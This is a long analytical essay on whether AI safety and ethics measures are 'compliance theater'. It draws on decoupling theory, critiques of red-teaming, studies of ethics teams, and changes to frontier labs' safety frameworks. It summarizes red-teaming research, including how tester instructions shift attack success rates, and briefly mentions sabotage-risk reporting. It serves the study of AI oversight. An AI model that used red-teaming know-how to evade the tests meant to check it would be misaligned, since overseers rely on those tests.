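# Compliance theater and decoupling in AI safety and ethics

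## What does it mean to call a safety measure theater?

Critics use the term "compliance theater" for visible safety or ethics measures that satisfy an audience without reducing the risk they are meant to address. In artificial intelligence, these measures include published ethics principles, in-house ethics teams, tests before a model's release, outside audits, and the documentation that some laws now require. Companies cite them as evidence of responsibility, but critics respond that they reassure regulators, customers and the press while leaving the systems about as dangerous as before.

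The terms used to criticize safety measures as theater are older than the current AI industry. The theater metaphor comes from writing on security. The idea of decoupling comes from sociology, where it means a lasting gap between an organization's formal structure (its policies, offices and procedures) and its actual work. Michael Power described auditing as a ritual of verification, and Lauren Edelman used the term legal endogeneity for the way courts and regulators come to accept companies' own compliance structures as proof of compliance.

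Someone who calls a safety measure theater may mean that the company did not follow its own rule, that it followed the rule but the rule did no good, or that it adopted the rule in bad faith. People often confuse these claims, though each needs different evidence and can be true without the others. For example, a company might adopt a testing rule only to keep a regulator away and still catch dangerous flaws with it. Another might have the best intentions and run every test on schedule, yet learn nothing because the tests cover the wrong dangers.

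### Why organizations keep structures that do not guide the work

*Institutionalized Organizations* (Meyer and Rowan, 1977) gives the standard account of decoupling. It starts from researchers' repeated findings that staff broke the rules, decisions went unimplemented, and inspection was too vague to coordinate much. These findings conflicted with the view among theorists of the time that organization charts, departments and written procedures spread because they coordinate complicated work efficiently. If formal structure did so little to coordinate work, something else had to explain why organizations had so much of it.

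Meyer and Rowan argued that organizations adopt such structures to gain legitimacy. Law, professional training and public opinion define what a proper organization has, such as a personnel department or a safety program. Meyer and Rowan called these shared prescriptions "myths" because people take them for granted whatever their effect on results, though a myth in this sense can be sound. An organization that lacks an expected part looks negligent and has more trouble getting money and trust. One of their examples was No Smoking signs, which a building needs to avoid a charge of negligence, whether or not anyone enforces them. Another was econometric forecasts, which may go unread or disbelieved but help a plan look respectable to investors and, after a failure, let managers show that they acted prudently.

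The structure then conflicts with the work. General rules fit particular cases badly, they cost money to follow, and rules from different sources contradict each other. A government curriculum, for example, may not suit the pupils in a particular class. An organization could refuse the rules, but it would lose the support that comes with them. It could admit that its structure does not fit its work, but that would defeat the purpose of having the structure. It could promise reform, but that would concede that the present structure is inadequate. An organization that decouples avoids these problems by keeping the structure for outsiders to see and letting its staff work informally.

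An organization's formal structure can stay decoupled from its actual work only if nobody looks too closely. Its goals drift toward things it can always show it has done. Hospitals, in Meyer and Rowan's phrase, "treat, not cure, patients", and try to ignore cure rates. Schools produce students and play down measures of what the students learned. Inspections still happen because everyone expects a modern organization to have them, but they become ceremonial, since real ones would put the inconsistencies on record. Accrediting agencies and government departments mostly accept credentials and categories at face value, which keeps their relationship with the organization more stable than constant checking would.

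Meyer and Rowan did not intend their account as an exposé. They wrote that staff who believe in the organization work around its impractical rules by sorting things out among themselves, and that the resulting confidence is "in no way fraudulent". They took no position on whether decoupled organizations serve society worse overall. They expected decoupling in organizations whose output is hard to appraise. A customer can inspect a car, but safety work is much harder to appraise because its product is an accident that does not happen. This gives some reason to suspect, but not to conclude, that decoupling occurs in AI safety before looking at any particular company.

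The same reasoning helps explain why organizations in one field adopt the same formal structures, which sociologists call institutional isomorphism. In 1983, Paul DiMaggio and Walter Powell proposed that three pressures cause it, and *Isomorphism, Diffusion and Decoupling* (Boxenbaum and Jonsson, 2017) reviews how the idea has developed since. Coercive pressure comes from states and other parties that can impose sanctions or withhold money. Mimetic pressure comes from uncertainty, which leads organizations to copy peers that seem successful. Normative pressure comes largely from professions, whose members bring the same training and sense of proper conduct to each employer.

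When several companies publish similar safety policies, we can infer little from the similarity about whether the policies work. The companies may have copied something useful. Researchers also have trouble measuring how similar organizations are. Boxenbaum and Jonsson cite a study of British public bodies that found a lot of similarity when the researchers measured compliance with outside pressure, but much less when they measured convergence on a common practice.

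### Two kinds of gap

Meyer and Rowan's examples cover two different situations, a distinction that Patricia Bromley and Walter Powell made explicit in *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk* (2012). In policy–practice decoupling, an organization does not carry out a stated rule, as with a No Smoking sign that everyone ignores. In means–ends decoupling, it carries out the rule but the rule does not achieve its purpose, as with a hospital that follows correct procedure for every patient and cures few of them.

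Bromley and Powell thought the means–ends gap had become the more common and more consequential of the two, as growing demands for accountability push organizations to do what they say. When this gap leaves organizations unable to see clearly whether an activity serves its goal, they add more internal structures to monitor it, reform themselves repeatedly, and often divert resources from the goal. A useless safety procedure is therefore worse than none if it occupies people who would otherwise be looking for real hazards.

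Closing the gap between rules and practice can open a gap between practice and purpose. Wijen (2014), in *Means Versus Ends in Opaque Institutional Fields*, made this argument about voluntary sustainability standards, such as those for certified timber and fish. In these trades, it is hard to see what producers do and to trace or measure the effects. The natural defense against cheating is to write concrete, uniform rules that an inspector can check, and to attach strong incentives to them. But uniform rules suit varied local conditions badly and leave producers little room to judge how to reach the goal, so a standard can get full compliance and still miss its purpose.

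Wijen's argument is theoretical, and some of the field studies Wijen cites found that such standards helped, while others found little or no effect. Still, the mechanism applies easily enough to AI. A rule such as "file a test report before each release" is simple to check because it leaves out whether the test was any good.

### Deceit, muddle and repair

Neither gap establishes motive. In *Faking It or Muddling Through?* (2012), Crilly, Zollo and Hansen studied 17 multinational corporations that had all adopted policies on corporate social responsibility, though only some carried them out consistently. They interviewed 169 executives and 190 outsiders, such as campaigners, regulators and union representatives, and compared firms of similar size within the same industry.

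Six of the firms fit one of two patterns of decoupling. At three of them, the gap between policy and practice was deliberate. Outsiders could not easily see what these firms did, managers regarded social responsibility mainly as a way to limit risks and costs, and the unit in charge of it was part of communications or corporate relations. At the other three, nobody seems to have planned the gap. Outsiders wanted incompatible things, managers disagreed about what the policy required, and local units acted independently. One environmental campaigner who had visited a technology company's factories in China thought that people at headquarters did not know enough about conditions there. These unplanned gaps appeared even where firms would have had trouble hiding their failings, which counts against deceit as the explanation.

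Companies that could hide their neglect of a policy did not always neglect it. Two food companies in the study faced the same poorly informed outsiders, but only one neglected its policy. The other carried it out because its managers saw business opportunities in it and needed outsiders' trust to pursue them. Crilly and colleagues chose their firms to include cases of both deceit and muddle, so the even split between the two doesn't show how common either is elsewhere. The study does show that a company's failure to follow its policy is weak evidence of bad faith.

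A policy adopted for show can also come to govern practice, a process called recoupling. András Tilcsik's *From Ritual to Reality* (2010) traces a case inside a post-Communist government agency. The agency adopted a formal budgeting system to satisfy outsiders, while its senior officials kept dividing the money by their own judgment. But it hired trained staff to produce the budget documents, and they believed in the method. As these staff grew in number and rose to positions of authority, they began to use it for actual decisions. One case cannot show how often this happens, but it is a good reason to ask who staffs a measure that looks ceremonial, and whether those people are gaining or losing influence.

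### Security theater

*In Praise of Security Theater* (Schneier, 2007) defines the term as security "primarily designed to make you feel more secure". Its example is a maternity ward where every baby wore a radio-tagged ankle bracelet that set off an alarm at the doors. About 233 babies had been abducted in the United States over 22 years, or about 1 in 375,000 births, while infant mortality was 1 in 145. Schneier concluded that hospitals used the bracelets mainly to calm mothers while staff took their babies away for tests.

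Schneier had often attacked security theater, but he defended the bracelets because they were cheap and brought mothers' exaggerated fears closer to the actual risk. They also protected the hospital in court, where a jury would hear from a weeping mother as well as a statistician. Schneier still thought most security theater was a bad trade-off, and warned that politicians and corporations usually use it to make people feel safer without doing the hard work of making them safer.

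That defense depends on knowing the risk. Schneier could call the mothers' fear excessive because he could compare it with 22 years of abduction figures. No such record exists for the gravest harms that people fear from AI, so a company that soothes the public cannot show in the same way that it is correcting an exaggerated fear. Compliance theater also differs from security theater in Schneier's sense because it depends on what a measure does rather than what it is for, so a test that its designers sincerely believed in can turn out to be compliance theater.

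### The case of red-teaming

Red-teaming means testing a system by deliberately trying to make it fail or cause harm. The practice came to AI from military exercises and cybersecurity. Policymakers soon favored it, and the 2023 US executive order on AI mentioned it eight times. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI: Silver Bullet or Security Theater?* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 104 research papers and the public record of six exercises, covering models from OpenAI, Microsoft, DeepMind and Anthropic and an event at the hacker conference DEF CON.

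Feffer and colleagues found no agreement on what red-teaming is, who should do it or what to report afterwards. Crowdworkers with limited time kept returning to whichever harms were easiest to provoke, so harder ones may have gone untested. Only three of the six exercises led to published examples of the bad behavior that testers had found. All six turned up problems, but none led to a decision against release. The companies proposed or made fixes, but often described them so vaguely that an outsider could not tell whether the problem was gone. Feffer and colleagues also argued that conflicts of interest may keep an internal team from ever recommending that a release be blocked, while an external team that would recommend it often has no power to block it.

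The same review also contains the best evidence against calling red-teaming theater. In all six cases, red-teaming exposed harmful behavior that more systematic methods seemed to have missed, so the tests were not empty. Feffer and colleagues used the word "theater" for the practice of offering red-teaming as an answer to every regulatory concern. They acknowledged that companies may do more than they disclose publicly.

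Work since then has described the faults more precisely but has not fixed most of them. In *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025), Microsoft's red team acknowledged "a healthy dose of skepticism" about whether current efforts are effective. Participants in a December 2024 workshop held by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) agreed that the field had no best practices. CSET (2025) observed that people take "we will red-team this AI model for safety" as an assurance that the model will be safe. Red-teaming cannot support that assurance, because it can prove that a weakness exists but not that there are none.

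Later in 2025, *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) criticized AI red-teaming for focusing too narrowly on technical flaws in models, and *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (2025) contrasted its unclear reporting with cybersecurity's strong reporting culture. By February 2026, standards had begun to set out what such testing should involve, but *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies for Assurance and Security* (2026) still listed traceable links between findings and fixes as one of the things automated red-teaming would need to provide.

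The most useful follow-up to the 2024 review, by the same lead author, is *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (Feffer, Qian and colleagues, 2026). It examined 228 red-teaming exercises and methods and found that the instructions to testers vary along thirteen dimensions, from their length to whether they define harm. Some published reports mention red-teaming without describing the instructions. The researchers then rewrote five real sets of instructions to name different harms at different levels of detail, which produced 45 versions. One AI model used these versions to make 22,500 attacks on five models, including itself.

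Changing the type of harm named in the instructions changed the odds of a successful attack by a factor of about 1.24 on average, and changing the model under attack changed them by about 1.31. A low success rate may therefore reflect the instructions nearly as much as the model, and a test cannot rule out harms that its instructions left out. Attacks succeeded 21.7 percent of the time when the instructions included worked examples and 14.4 percent when they did not, although that comparison rests on five templates that also differ in other ways. All the attackers were AI models, so the size of the effect on human testers is unknown. Still, this is a measurable form of means–ends decoupling, because a company could run exactly the test it promised and learn little about the danger that matters.

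### An invented example

A hypothetical case shows how much the usual evidence can prove. Suppose a lab requires a red team to test every model and file a report before launch. Over three years, the lab makes 20 releases and files 20 reports, six of them dated after the launch. It never changes, delays or cancels a release because of a report.

The six late reports show policy–practice decoupling, because the rule required a report before launch and in 30 percent of cases there was none. The red team may still have finished testing in time and written up its results afterwards, which the test logs would show. The dates don't show whether the tests were useful. They also don't show why the reports were late, since an overworked team or a contemptuous management would produce the same delays.

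A critic will probably make more of the fact that no release changed, which resembles what Feffer and colleagues found in 2024. This is weaker evidence of theater than it seems. Only 14 of the 20 reports arrived in time to change a launch. Those 14 may have changed nothing because the red team asks easy questions, finds little, and has its report ignored. But the rule may also work so well that there is nothing left to change by the time the report arrives. Developers who know that a red team is coming may look for the same flaws months ahead and fix them, much as a restaurant cleans its kitchen before an inspection. The rule would then have reduced the risk, but the reports would not show this.

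Other records could tell these apart.

| Record | If the test is empty | If developers fix problems early |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Dated engineering logs | No more safety fixes than before the rule existed | A rise in safety fixes ahead of each test, starting when the rule came in |
| Red-team tests of earlier drafts of the model | Few findings at any stage | Many findings in early drafts, few in the final version |
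| Flaws that the lab plants on purpose | The red team misses most of them | The red team finds most of them |
| Incidents after launch | Users soon meet harms of the kind the team tested for | Such harms become rarer than before the rule |

The planted flaws are the clearest test of the red team's skill, since the lab knows the right answer in advance. They cannot show whether the rule changed what developers did. The engineering logs are the most important evidence for that, ideally compared with logs from a similar product that the rule did not cover, because developers might have been improving anyway. Incident counts are the weakest of the four, because harms are rare and a year with few incidents across 20 releases may be luck.

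A less charitable possibility is that the red team finds serious flaws and management releases the model anyway. The reports would show this if they list severe problems that were still open on launch day. Judging motive requires different evidence: minutes of the meeting that adopted the rule, messages about the six late reports, the red team's budget, and whether the team answers to the people who build the models or to the communications department.

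## Do corporate ethics principles and ethics teams change what gets built?

Published principles are the easiest ethics measure for a company to adopt, and they multiplied in the late 2010s. Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019) compared 84 documents containing ethical principles or guidelines for AI, 88 percent of them released after 2016. Private companies issued 19 and government agencies 18. Others came from the G7, Amnesty International and an international federation of trade unions. No principle appeared in all 84 documents, but transparency appeared in 73, justice and fairness in 68, avoiding harm in 60, responsibility in 60 and privacy in 47.

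Some of this agreement comes from how the documents were coded. The "justice and fairness" category included terms as different as diversity, accessibility and redress. The documents also diverged on what should be done. For example, private companies mostly suggested technical solutions to achieve transparency, while data protection offices and nonprofits were the main supporters of audits.

The convergence probably reflects both real agreement and imitation. A trade union and a software company have little reason to copy each other, so if both call for fairness, they probably value it in the abstract. But companies could also copy each other's documents (the institutional isomorphism described earlier), which is easiest when the wording commits nobody to anything. Jobin and colleagues counted principles but did not trace who borrowed from whom, so we can't tell from their figures how much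 was agreement and how much was imitation. The principles' vagueness matters more to the charge of compliance theater, because if a company promises fairness without saying what would count as unfair, nobody can show that it broke the promise.

### Ethics washing and ethics bashing

Critics soon suspected that companies were using ethics to keep legislators away. Wagner (2018), in *Ethics as an escape from regulation*, argued that ethics had become the "easy" or "soft" option for governments and companies that could not or would not regulate. One example was a conference panel at which a member of Google DeepMind's ethics team kept stressing how ethically the company behaved. DeepMind was then facing a scandal because it had received the health data of 1.6 million people without a legal basis, which she blamed on the British government.

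Wagner wanted to keep ethics frameworks and proposed six minimum conditions for taking one seriously. They include regular participation by outsiders, independent oversight, and a clear statement of what happens when the company's commitments conflict with the law. Outsiders can check most of these conditions without guessing at motives, but a company could meet all six and still build the same products.

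The philosopher Thomas Metzinger belonged to the expert group that wrote the European Commission's 2019 guidelines on trustworthy AI, and he described its work to Klöver and Fanta in *No red lines*. Of the group's 52 members, 23 came from companies, three came from industry lobbies, and only four were experts in ethics. The group asked Metzinger and a colleague to draw up "red lines", meaning uses of AI that Europe should rule out. Their list included research on autonomous weapons, the scoring of citizens, and automated identification of people by their faces. According to Metzinger, industry members then pushed to remove the term, and neither "red lines" nor "non-negotiable" appeared in the final text. He called such practices ethics washing, meaning that companies join ethical debates to postpone or prevent legislation.

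The evidence for the deletions is stronger than the evidence for the motive. Two academic members threatened to leave unless the group dropped a section on long-term risks, so industry was not behind every deletion. In an op-ed excerpted in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Expert commentary*, Metzinger called the guidelines a compromise he was not proud of, but still the best in the world on the subject. There is some evidence that the process delayed regulation, because the group suspended its discussion of legislation in November 2018 for fear of finishing the guidelines late. The EU still adopted its AI Act in 2024, which bans social scoring and restricts live facial recognition by police but does not cover military uses.

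Bietti (2020), in *From Ethics Washing to Ethics Bashing*, accepted that ethics washing was increasing and that people had used the word "ethics" to push for deregulation. But Bietti also criticized "ethics bashing", the critics' mistake of treating moral philosophy as nothing more than corporate ethics boards and similar devices. The warning is fair, because a company's misuse of an ethics board doesn't show whether the board's objections were right or whether a better-placed board would have been useful. We also can't infer much from it about the people the company hired to do the work.

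### What ethics staff can and cannot do

Two interview studies describe the jobs of people who do ethics work at technology companies. For *Owning Ethics*, Metcalf, Moss and boyd (2019) interviewed 17 people at companies with more than 1,000 employees and did fieldwork at industry meetings. They called these workers "ethics owners", because in corporate language someone who "owns" a project is responsible for it across the organization. For *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics*, Ali, Christin and colleagues (2023) interviewed 25 people, most of them current or former ethics workers, and spent about 40 hours at talks, conferences and webinars. They had contacted more than 150 people, and many refused, some because of non-disclosure agreements. Neither sample can show how common a problem is, but the two studies found ethics work failing in very similar ways.

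The ethics workers mostly met with goodwill but lacked the authority to require anything. A former ethics worker at a large company told Ali and colleagues that sometimes no vice president would back the team if it got in the way of a launch. Product managers controlled the schedule and the budget, and they often brought in ethics staff after a model was trained, when there was little time left to change it. Academics had repeatedly criticized one
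director's part of his company for racial bias in its algorithms, but the director, who worked outside the ethics teams, said he had never needed to consult the company's fairness team because the company was well managed and problems rarely came up.

Product metrics made the lack of authority worse. Companies judged teams by revenue, user numbers or engagement, and ethics staff had no comparable figure to offer. One intern at a company whose business depended on engagement had the job of finding proof that it would lose more money by leaving its platform unchanged than by slowing it down. He never saw proof that strong, so the company carried on as before. Metcalf and colleagues had heard much the same four years earlier, when meetings of ethics owners nearly always turned to the problem of how to include some measure of ethics in staff performance reviews.

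Workers therefore had to rely on persuasion. One avoided the words "fairness" and "ethics" and offered to help teams make a better product. Another found out who had the most influence on a team before presenting his results. These methods sometimes worked, but the outcome depended on who was present, and reorganizations kept breaking up the relationships. The intern, for example, had three bosses in three months. The work could also be risky for the workers. The one who looked for influential colleagues had left an earlier employer because he expected to become a whistleblower with no protection.

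Having to persuade others also shapes what ethics staff can ask for. Metcalf and colleagues identified three beliefs that their interviewees had to work within: that the industry's talented people are the best judges of hard problems, that technology can solve social problems, and that the market rewards the best solutions. Engineers will accept a checklist or a bias-testing tool because it fits all three beliefs, while the objection that a product should not exist fits none. Even so, several people interviewed by Ali and colleagues described a problem whose right solution was to leave AI out of the feature.

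Ethics workers saw product managers as the people who decide. *Guardrails versus Gatekeepers* (Smith, Luka and colleagues, 2026), based on 25 interviews and a survey of 303 people in product roles, found that most product managers instead saw themselves as "guardrails" who uphold standards set higher up. They left ethical decisions to senior management, and some assumed that another team had already dealt with the matter. Together, the studies suggest that ethics workers and product managers each tend to think someone else has the authority to stop a launch.

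In the survey, 77 percent said they were challenged by a lack of clarity about what "responsibility" looks like. About 47 percent had taken steps to protect data privacy, which a manager can do alone, but only 25 percent had audited a generative AI tool and 14 percent had done adversarial testing such as red-teaming. Managers whose companies had a policy on generative AI were much more likely to report adversarial testing. Smith and colleagues say up to fourteen times more likely, but their figure of 14.44 is an odds ratio. If 3 in 100 managers without a policy did such testing, that ratio would imply about 31 in 100 with one, or ten times as many. Starting from 25 in 100, it would imply 83 in 100, only about three times as many.

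This is still a large association, and it counts against the view that written policies are always empty. It doesn't show that the policies caused the testing, since a company that already tests its products may be more likely to write a policy about it. The managers reported their own behavior, and the survey also included people who only used generative AI tools in their daily work. Google funded the study.

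### Sincere staff, limited institutions

Profit may not be the whole problem. Do-Ngoc and Carmel (2026) tested this in *Beyond the principle-practice gap* by interviewing 14 people who design or govern AI systems for fighting human trafficking, a field where nearly everyone shares a moral purpose. The interviewees worked in law enforcement, business, research and support for survivors. Many held sincere ethical commitments, but their professions and institutions affected which problems they recognized as ethical and which ones they could act on.

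Some of the most important choices in these systems look purely technical. For example, a system might search online escort advertisements for signs of trafficking, but the same signs appear in advertisements for consensual sex work, so choosing them as data affects who comes under suspicion. Someone trained to look for evidence may see a detection problem, while someone who supports survivors may see a risk of surveillance. If the developers settle the question as a matter of data quality, later ethics reviewers may never hear of it. The study is small and relied heavily on contacts and referrals, but it gives a good reason not to treat every gap between principle and practice as hypocrisy.

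In *Ethics Suppression in AI Development*, Frimpong (2026) puts more weight on competition. Frimpong uses "ethics suppression" for cases where ethical oversight remains in place but loses influence over decisions because releases speed up and reviewers cannot escalate their concerns. This differs from ethics washing because the company may have set up the oversight sincerely. The idea is plausible and fits the interviews, but Frimpong's evidence is weak. The study covers Google, OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft and uses only public documents. Frimpong chose companies that had both strong competitive pressure and a public controversy over governance, so finding the two together in this sample does not show that they are linked. A better test would follow one company's reviews before and after a rival's release, or include firms under less pressure.

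### Products that changed and teams that closed

Ethics staff sometimes change products. The people Ali and colleagues interviewed had good experiences when a team consulted them at the design stage, and a few worked at companies where a committee had to approve sensitive uses. None of the interviewees named a product, but some cases are public.

In 2020, Twitter users complained that its automatic photo cropping favored white faces over Black ones. The company's machine-learning ethics team tested the algorithm on pairs of photographs and published the results in May 2021. The algorithm departed from equal treatment by 8 percent in favor of women over men and by 4 percent in favor of white people over Black people. The team concluded that people should decide for themselves how to crop a picture, and Twitter began showing ordinary photos in full on its mobile apps. The ethics team was only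 partly responsible for the change, since users had raised the problem and Twitter had already promised to rely less on automatic cropping. In June 2022, Microsoft announced it would retire facial-analysis features intended to infer a person's emotions, age and gender, after reviewing them against its internal Responsible AI Standard.

Ethics teams may have changed or stopped more products than outsiders know of. Metcalf and colleagues noted that companies rarely talk about products they chose not to launch. Scandals become public more often than canceled features do, so the public record understates how effective ethics teams are, though nobody outside the companies can say by how much.

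Management may close an ethics team because it has started to cause delay or embarrassment. A team that never gets in the way costs little to keep and is good for the company's image, so there is less reason to close it. Closures are easy to see, but they don't prove that a team was decorative, as critics often assume.

Google's external AI ethics council fits neither account well. Google announced it in March 2019 and canceled it in early April, after thousands of employees objected to one member, the president of the conservative Heritage Foundation. The council ended too soon to show whether it would have influenced products or been ignored, so its failure is mainly evidence that Google chose the members badly.

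The departures of Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell, who co-led Google's Ethical AI team, are better evidence that ethics work had begun to conflict with the company's interests. Gebru left in December 2020 after managers told her to withdraw a paper on the risks of large language models or remove the Google authors' names. She said Google had fired her, but Google said it had accepted her resignation. In February 2021 Google fired Mitchell, saying she had moved confidential files outside the company. Managers would have had little reason to fight over the paper if they had thought it harmless. But the dispute was over a research paper and does not show that the team could change or stop a product.

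Twitter's ethics team is a clear example of a team that did real work and was still closed. It had tested the company's cropping algorithm. In November 2022, soon after Elon Musk bought Twitter, the company laid off nearly all of the team. It laid off about half its workforce at the same time, so the closure is not good evidence that the team had become a nuisance.

Microsoft's case is harder to interpret. In March 2023, during wider layoffs, the company cut the last members of its Ethics and Society team, which had helped product teams apply its principles during design. The newsletter Platformer reported that an executive had earlier told the team that company leaders were pressing hard to get OpenAI's models to customers quickly. This suggests that the team's work had become inconvenient. But Microsoft kept its Office of Responsible AI, which sets the company's rules, so it had not given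 up ethics review. The effect of the closure depends on whether anyone took over the work with product teams. Researchers could check this by comparing the changes ethics staff requested and obtained before and after March 2023, if design records list them.

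## Do frontier labs' safety commitments constrain them?

A frontier lab is a company that develops the most capable general-purpose AI models. Several labs have made promises more specific than ethics principles, mainly in frontier safety frameworks. These published policies link dangerous capabilities to tests, safeguards and release decisions. Anthropic published the first framework in September 2023, and 11 other companies had published their own by early 2026.

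### How a framework is meant to work

A framework starts with a capability threshold, a description of something a model could do that would make severe harm much more likely. One threshold in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is the capability to significantly help someone with an undergraduate science degree make and use a chemical or biological weapon. The lab tests each new model for the capability, often on a version without the usual refusals, since refusals could hide what the model can do.

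If the model reaches the threshold, the lab must have certain safeguards, which might include filters that block dangerous answers and security against theft of the model's weights (the learned numbers needed to run it). Someone with authority then decides whether to go ahead. In the strict version, the lab must stop until its safeguards are ready, and without that requirement the framework is only advisory.

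### What outsiders found in the promises

In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored 12 frameworks on 65 weighted criteria taken from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34 percent, Cohere scored lowest at 8 percent, and the median was 18 percent. The standard is demanding, but a company that adopted the best practice among its peers on every criterion would have scored 54 percent.

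The wording of the commitments matters more than their total scores. Many companies wrote that they "may consider" major steps such as pausing development, and often left it unclear who had the final say. All 12 companies scored below 25 percent on defining how much risk they would accept. This wording is as hard to enforce as the vague ethics principles of the late 2010s. Stelling and colleagues scored documents, so a lab's practice could be better or worse than its score. Several labs have since revised their frameworks.

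In 2023 and 2024, 16 companies signed eight voluntary commitments to the White House, covering matters such as red-teaming, security and public reporting. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) split these into 30 yes-or-no indicators and checked whether each company had published evidence of meeting them by the end of 2024. The average score was 53 percent. OpenAI scored 83 percent and Apple scored 13 percent.

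A zero in this study means the researchers found too little public evidence that a company had kept a commitment, not necessarily that the company had broken it. The average score for protecting model weights was only 17 percent, but companies have good reason not to publish their defenses, and some signatories barely develop models. Apple had signed only five months before the cutoff. High scores are ambiguous too, because a company gets full credit for things it would have done anyway.

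The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, had seven experts grade nine companies for its *AI Safety Index* (2026). Anthropic got a C+ overall, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C. The index also reported that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or voided pledges to pause on their own if a model approached a danger threshold. For example, OpenAI's framework lets it adjust its safeguards in response to what other developers release if it announces the change publicly, does not raise the overall risk of severe harm, and remains more protective than those developers.

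Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* points out that the institute has long pressed for aggressive action and that several of the graders share its worries. This is a reason to be cautious about the letter grades, but it matters less for the finding about pauses, which anyone can check by comparing old and new versions of the frameworks.

### What Anthropic rewrote

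Anthropic's February 24, 2026 rewrite was the most disputed of these changes. Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund of GovAI, an AI policy think tank, compared the old and new versions in detail.

| Subject | Before the rewrite | Version 3.0 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Required safeguards are not ready | Pause development and deployment, with an exception if a competitor was reaching the threshold without equivalent safeguards | No general pledge to pause; delay if Anthropic has a clear lead, or if all its closest competitors have strong safeguards |
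| Security against theft by states | Anthropic's own commitment for more capable models | A recommendation to the whole industry |
| AI that can do an entry-level researcher's job | Written case that Anthropic has reduced the risks to acceptable levels | Threshold removed; a higher one, for AI that doubles the pace of progress, remains |
| Public reporting | Reports on individual models | Also a report on overall risk every three to six months, and a roadmap of non-binding goals |

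Anthropic's main reason was a collective action problem. It argued that if one careful lab pauses while others go ahead, the least careful labs set the pace, and the lab that paused loses its ability to do safety research. Anthropic also argued that the old policy gave it a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, because admitting it would trigger very burdensome safeguards or even a pause. Holden Karnofsky, the policy's lead author, added in *responsible scaling policy v3* that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy, though people could easily get the impression that it was binding.

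In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund moved from a negative view to a more positive one. They noted that Anthropic had not lowered any safeguard already in use, and they preferred an honest statement of limits to a promise the company would not keep. But they thought that dropping the pledge made Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, and that the new reports still leave the company "grading its own homework".

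The collective action problem is real, and it makes a voluntary pledge weakest when keeping it would hurt the lab most, which is also when the public would most need it. Anthropic acknowledged that the situation it feared had "not yet arisen", which means it gave up the pledge before a competitor had forced it to choose.

### Breaking a rule and rewriting it

A lab that breaks one of its safety rules is engaging in policy–practice decoupling, but a lab that first rewrites the rule to permit the same behavior is not, so a count of violations will leave out the second case.

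In October 2024, Anthropic disclosed that it had finished its latest round of tests three days after the three-month deadline, and that some tests had lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities. It judged that these lapses posed minimal risk. It then extended the interval between tests to six months, explaining that the shorter one led to rushed, lower-quality tests. The change may well have been an improvement, but it also meant that tests finished as late as these would now meet the deadline.

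The threshold for automated research is a more serious case. On February 10, 2026, Anthropic determined that its model Claude Opus 4.6 could not do the work of an entry-level researcher, but said it was getting harder to rule this out with confidence. Two weeks later, version 3.0 of its policy removed that threshold. The timing looks bad, but Anthropic had already published a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6, even though its determination meant the policy did not require one, so it was not simply avoiding the work.

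In a securities filing of November 10, 2026, Anthropic stated that it had met the higher threshold, which is for doubling the pace of AI progress. It based this on what it expected of future models rather than on current ones. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compares the filing with earlier drafts. Under the policy, Anthropic now plans to log and monitor its internal AI development closely, pursue ambitious security research, and test its models' alignment more systematically. Reaching the threshold does not by itself require a pause.

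This fits Anthropic's argument about incentives, since the company declared a threshold once doing so had become easier. A critic could answer that the declaration was easy because it no longer committed the company to much.

Not every revision loosened the policy. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists five versions between February and July. One, in April, gave the company's outside trustees the power to request external reviews of its risk reports and to approve the reviewers.

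### Computing power and control of the board

Promises of resources are in principle easier to judge because they come with a number. In July 2023 OpenAI announced a new team, Superalignment, to work on how to control AI much smarter than people, and promised it 20 percent of the computing power the company had secured by then, over four years. In May 2024 Fortune reported, citing people familiar with the team's work, that the team had never received anything close to that share and that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down its requests for more. Jan Leike, who co-led the team, resigned that month and wrote that it had sometimes been "struggling for compute". OpenAI then dissolved the team and moved its work into other research groups.

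OpenAI's promise was smaller than it sounded, because the 20 percent applied only to the computing power it had in mid-2023, and it was quickly buying more. Spread evenly over four years, the promise came to 5 percent of that stock a year. OpenAI could in theory have delivered most of it in the later years, but it closed the team after ten months and never published figures showing that it had kept the promise. This is the best example of policy–practice decoupling among the labs' large commitments, though the evidence for the amounts comes mostly from unnamed insiders.

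OpenAI's board was supposed to be a stronger check because a nonprofit controlled the company and its directors owed their duty to the mission rather than to investors. On November 17, 2023, they fired the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with them. Nearly all the staff threatened to leave, many for Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor. Altman was back within five days, and three of the four directors who had removed him left the board. The directors had not cited a dangerous model, so the episode did not directly test safety oversight, but it showed that a board can have the legal power to remove a chief executive and still be unable to keep him out.

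In October 2025 OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public mission. The nonprofit kept about 26 percent of the shares and the right to appoint and remove the company's directors, and its safety committee can stop a release. This is a strong formal power, but the nonprofit and the company had nearly the same board members, and the committee has not publicly blocked a major model.

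Anthropic's equivalent is the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees hold no financial stake in the company and elect some of its directors. *Anthropic's corporate structure*, by the pseudonymous writer loops (2026), described the board just before Anthropic went public. The trust could choose four of the seven directors, but one of its seats was vacant. That left three directors chosen by the trust and three by shareholders, with the chief executive, Dario Amodei, able to break a tie. The trust could have regained a majority by filling the seat. The agreement that governs the trust is not public.

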